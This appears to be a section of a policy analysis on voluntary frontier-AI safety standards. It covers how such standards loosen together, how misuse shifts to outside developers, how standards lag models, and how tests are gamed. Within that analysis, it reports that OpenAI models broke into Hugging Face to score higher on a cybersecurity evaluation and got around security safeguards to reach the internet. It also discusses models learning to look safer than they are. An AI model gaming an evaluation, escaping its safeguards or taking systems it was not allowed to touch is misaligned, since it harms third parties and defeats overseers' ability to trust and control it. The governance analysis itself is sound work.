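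A programme also needs both inspection and sanctions. The chemical association could expel members, but it relied on their own reports and could not reliably tell which ones deserved it. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment knew exactly who was free riding, but could only respond with a bad grade. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can see what a company does and have no stake in the result.

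Fear of regulation helped create both industrial programmes, so a distant threat from government is apparently not enough to make such a programme work. The NRC made a difference because it could act on what INPO found. Like INPO, the industry's planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have a small membership and technically skilled staff, but no American agency can currently halt the release of a model on the Authority's advice.

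## How joint efforts stall, reverse or miss the risk

A joint effort can fail even after companies join and begin contributing. Members may loosen their rules together, or misuse may move to developers that never joined. Models may improve faster than anyone revises the standard, and developers may learn to score well on a test without improving safety.

### Commitments that loosen together

OpenAI's safety framework has a section called "Marginal risk". If another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. Its reasoning is that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own precautions can reduce it. OpenAI set itself four conditions:

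- it must rigorously confirm that the other release has happened;
- lowering its safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must announce the change publicly;
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information that supports this.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it in April 2025. The conditions are fairly strict for one company acting once, but small steps by several companies add up. Suppose a careless release creates 10 units of risk, and four other developers then each relax their safeguards enough to add 0.5. Each raises the total by 5% or less and can call that insignificant, but together they raise it by 20%. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards once the other developer has fixed its own.

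In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind stated more generally that its measures would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted by Anterola and colleagues). This fairly describes a weakest-link problem and does not by itself permit weaker safeguards. But Google DeepMind may also consider less protected public models when it decides how much remaining risk to accept, so a competitor's carelessness can affect its decisions.

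Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, though GovAI points out that they always contained an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

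| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing development | Implied if safeguards were inadequate, with the exception for competitors | Firmly promised in only two situations |
| Existing bioweapon protections | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
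| Cyberattacks | Under "active assessment", with no threshold | Removed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Removed |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding goals |

Removing the cyber category eliminated no required safeguards, because the old entry had none. In that entry, Anthropic acknowledged that cyber abilities could pose serious risks but did not define the threshold. The company did not explain the removal. GovAI suggests it may have concluded that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The timing was still poor, because by April Anthropic's own Mythos Preview had completed the simulated attack on a corporate network.

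Anthropic (2026) gave the difficulty of measuring danger as one reason for the wider rewrite. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. This uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case for persuading others to act. The US government had also turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to provide some of the planned safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had described its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible".

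Anthropic's central argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened, which means it loosened its promises in anticipation of what others might do.

Anthropic's two remaining binding promises to delay both apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close competitor whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is the situation Anthropic expects. For other cases, it writes that it would "strongly consider pausing". If it justifies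 going ahead largely by the risks that others already impose, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve.

The two companies' policies place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI must confirm that a competitor is careless before it lowers its safeguards. Anthropic needs strong evidence that its competitors are careful before the second promise binds it. So when nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, while Anthropic's promise to match has no effect. But Anthropic's basic bioweapon protections no longer depend on anyone else, while OpenAI's still do. A better policy would combine an unconditional minimum with stronger safeguards that a company could lower only after proving that a competitor is careless.

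Researchers at GovAI first reacted badly to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. They feared that it made the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely and that other companies would use it as an excuse. They later became more positive, because they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. The new version is more honest, but it drops the promise that would have been most embarrassing to break. GovAI proposed less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

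Companies can also strengthen their commitments together. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices. Amodei asks candidates who accept a job because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

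Recent events give this idea some support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model until at least January. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards later the same day.

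Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and the company is moving more than 100 extra employees from building models to safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not punish the company for waiting. The delay is still voluntary. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, listed the July text as the current version, so the delay rests on a public statement that the company can revise.

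An early sign that a company is loosening its safety policy is that the wording shifts from what the company will do to what the industry should do. Anthropic makes such changes easy to find by publishing a marked-up comparison with each new version, but it may publish a new policy on the day it takes effect. Developers could agree to give 60 days' notice before lowering any safeguard because of a competitor. During that time, an outside evaluator could check the claim about the competitor, and the competitor could fix the problem. The reduction should expire automatically once the competitor has caught up.

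### Misuse that moves to non-members

Safeguards can also work and still achieve little if attackers switch to a developer with weaker ones. Suppose people make 100 attempts to misuse AI models, spread equally over five developers. Four developers block 90% of the attempts, and the fifth blocks none. If nobody switches, 8 attempts succeed with the four and 20 with the fifth, or 28 in all. If 60% of the 72 blocked attempts move to the fifth developer, about 43 more succeed and the total rises to about 71.

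The next table shows what happens if the developers change their safeguards, assuming each blocked attempt moves at most once, from one of the four developers to the fifth.

| Safeguards | Successes if nobody switches | If 60% of blocked attempts switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Four developers block 90% | 28 | 71 |
| Four developers block 99% | 21 | 68 |
| Four block 90%, the fifth blocks 50% | 18 | 40 |
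| All five block 90% | 10 | 14 |

Making the four careful developers almost perfect prevents only about three more successes, while getting the fifth to block half of its attempts prevents about 32.

The 60% is an assumption, and some attackers would give up instead of switching. The fifth developer's model may also be too weak to help those who do switch. If it could help with only half of the attempts, the total would again be about 40, even without a filter. The amount of harm that shifts to unprotected models therefore depends on how far they lag behind the protected ones.

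Open-weight models matter most here. If the best of them are three months behind the best closed models, a filter on a closed model keeps a new capability from attackers for roughly three months. After that, attackers can download a similar open-weight model, remove any safeguards and run it on their own machines.

Three months can still help if defenders use them. After the Hugging Face incident, Altman said that developers may have to slow down "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden", Axios reported. Software companies could use the strongest closed models to find and fix their own security flaws before attackers get comparable help. Preparing for a biological attack takes much longer, because governments would have to stockpile equipment and develop vaccines.

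Image generators are a real example of this problem. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, reported that offenders were making such images with open models on their own computers. Major closed services already tried to block these requests. The charity's findings don't show how many offenders had first tried a closed service, so they don't provide a switching rate to replace the 60%.

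Chinese developers such as Moonshot release some of the leading open-weight models, so their participation is especially important. So far they have taken little part in the Seoul commitments or the EU code. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and has welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. Export controls could lengthen the lag, but they may also hinder coordination, because a Chinese developer may see little reason to adopt a standard promoted by companies that want to limit its access to chips.

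Anthropic's recommendations for the industry may give developers an incentive to bring in more members. Developers in a credible safety regime would need to protect their model weights only against attackers outside it, so each powerful actor that joined could lower the others' security costs. This works only if members can check on each other. Anthropic has warned that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", in a statement about pauses that Quartz quoted.

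Displacement would probably show up first in incident reports. If the reports name outside models more often after members tighten their safeguards, misuse is moving to those models. Members could respond by offering their filters free to any developer, and cloud companies that host open-weight models could run these filters for their customers. That would stop casual misuse by people who rely on hosted models, but not a determined group with its own hardware.

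### Standards that fall behind the models

OpenAI's Astra model shows how capability can overtake a standard. When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, still linking to the April 2025 announcement of the framework.

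OpenAI responded to the danger by requiring stronger safeguards for Astra, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. But it had to apply rules written before it had a model at that level.

Anthropic's releases give a rough idea of how much models improve while people draft standards. Mythos Preview came 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 and scored 16 points higher on the capabilities index described earlier. The table shows how many gains of that size would fit into each drafting period if the pace continued, which it may not.

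| Standard | Time to write or revise | Steps in model capability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | About 36 months | 8 |
| NIST's AI framework | 18 months | 4 |
| EU code of practice | Just over 9 months | 2 |
| Anthropic's policy, February to July 2026 | About 5 weeks per revision | 0.25 |

Only a company revising its own policy keeps up, but auditors and competitors can't easily build on a text that changes every five weeks, even when most changes are small. Detailed tests need frequent revision, while the rules on who may inspect a developer and what it must report can stay the same for years. Drafters should therefore put the tests and the rules in separate documents.

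Evidence can also arrive too late. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped with biological work, but stronger models are available by the time such studies end. A standard that requires conclusive proof will therefore regulate the previous generation of models. Developers can avoid this by applying safeguards until they can rule out the danger, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for biological risks.

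An expiry date forces the parties to revisit a standard, but its effect depends on what happens if they haven't agreed on a replacement by then. If a cyber standard lapses after twelve months, developers that dislike it have a reason to stall the talks. The rule that applies without an agreement should be stricter than the old standard, so that developers want the talks to finish on time. For example, each new model could need approval from an outside evaluator before release until the parties agree on a replacement.

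Automatic triggers base test updates on model performance instead of a fixed schedule. The parties could agree that once any two developers' models succeed in 80% of attempts at a shared test, the test's owner must publish a harder one within 60 days. Until the new test is published, developers would treat every model above 80% as if it had crossed the next threshold. This would sometimes impose costly safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, which is acceptable for a few weeks but a poor arrangement if the new test takes a year.

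Anthropic once had a trigger of this kind. It had promised to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models that needed the current one. In March 2025 it dropped this promise as unnecessarily complex, because dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat levels. The objection was reasonable, but dropping the promise also removed a fixed point by which the next tests had to be ready. The current policy has a weaker substitute. If Anthropic concludes that a model it has started using internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

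It may also be possible to slow model development. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. That is about 10% of the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, while 90 days is about 67%. Development would be delayed by less than the full wait, because researchers could keep working with older models. Fourteen days might be enough to run automated tests and read the results, but not to write a new standard.

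A test is nearing the end of its usefulness when the strongest models pass almost all of it, or when a newer model is already in use by the time evaluators finish their reports. Evaluators could publish the strongest models' scores and their own reporting times for every shared test, so that people could argue for a revision before a major failure.

### Better scores without better safety

Developers have strong reasons to tune their models to whatever a standard measures. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots. It took second place. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The ranking measures what users like, not safety, but a developer could similarly submit an unusually cautious version of its model for a safety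 test.

Models can also optimise for a test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in what Axios called "an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation". Such cheating makes a model look more capable than its honest work would. In a test for dangerous abilities, overstating capability is a safer error than understating it. In a test of good behaviour, the same tendency would be much more harmful, because a model that had learned what the graders wanted could look safer than it was.

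A higher score can even accompany weaker protection. Suppose a developer's safeguards block 80% of attempts to get dangerous help, whether an attacker sends a single message or holds a long conversation. The shared test uses only single messages. The developer moves its staff to that problem, and its safeguards now block 99% of single messages but only 70% of long conversations. If 30% of real attackers use single messages, the overall share of blocked attempts is

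0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 70% = 78.7%

The score has risen by 19 points, while real protection has fallen by just over one point. The developer only put its effort where customers and regulators would see the result, and it may not have intended to deceive anyone.

Counting documents has a similar weakness. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has published risk reports and a list of safety goals alongside the policy, and it has a separate document for legal requirements. A count would show progress even though the company dropped its implied promise to pause in the same period. GovAI considers the risk reports and goals valuable, but someone has to read them to decide whether they make up for dropping that promise.

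A goal is harder to game if it compares a company's work with that of outsiders. Anthropic aimed to find ways around its bioweapon classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. This comparison is more informative than a count of the flaws the company found alone. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and a company could make such a goal easier by offering outsiders smaller rewards.

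People who run a shared test should worry when scores improve but incidents don't become rarer, or when models do much better on old questions than on newly written ones. They could buy access to each product as ordinary customers some weeks after its release and repeat part of the test without warning. This would catch a developer that had submitted a special version for the official test or weakened its safeguards afterward.

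### The case against partial standards

Some critics argue that a partial standard can be worse than none. They say it slows the companies that follow it, so less careful companies take the lead, and it reassures the public and lawmakers, who then see less need for a real solution.

The first half of the argument depends on the size of the lead, because a delay shorter than a company's lead costs it money but doesn't change who is in front. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three months, as assumed above, Anthropic's six weeks would use up about half that lead, though closed competitors may be much closer. The argument also assumes that the companies that slow down are the careful ones. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some researchers also blame the company for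 pushing the industry towards models that build their own successors. If these critics are right, a delay at Anthropic reduces the danger directly.

Suppose that without a voluntary standard there is a 40% chance of a law that would halve the risk. The expected risk is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of its original level. Suppose also that a voluntary standard cuts the risk by 10%, whether or not the law passes. The next table shows how the expected risk depends on the standard's effect on the chance of a law.

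| Chance of a law once the standard exists | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 85.5% |
| 22% | 80% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 50% | 67.5% |

In this example, the standard does harm only if it cuts the chance of a law from 40% to below about 22%. Reassurance would have to be very effective to do that. But if the standard reduced the risk by only 2%, lowering the chance of a law to 36% would cancel its benefit. To do more good than harm, a weak standard therefore needs to improve the prospects for legislation, or at least leave them almost unchanged.

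A partial standard does the most damage when it replaces stronger rules. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised a revision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the draft not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei wrote the following month that any federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That removes much of the objection, because a weak federal rule does less harm if California can keep a stronger one.

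Supporters reply that voluntary standards help lawmakers write later laws, and the evidence partly supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. By the time California, New York and the EU began to require such frameworks, companies had already worked out what one could contain, so lawmakers had existing examples to draw on.

But the laws have some of the same weaknesses as the frameworks. Companies still choose many of their own thresholds, and California can more easily penalize a company for breaking a commitment than for making a vague one. The record also doesn't show that voluntary frameworks made legislation come sooner. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help build agreement on the risks and prompt governments to act, but admitted in February 2026 that this had mostly not happened.

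Whether a partial standard reassures people too much depends largely on what its members have to publish. A certificate that mentions only the tests a company has passed gives lawmakers a reason to relax, whereas they have a reason to legislate if the company reports that the remaining risk is too high and that no company can fix it alone. Anthropic's current policy requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models.
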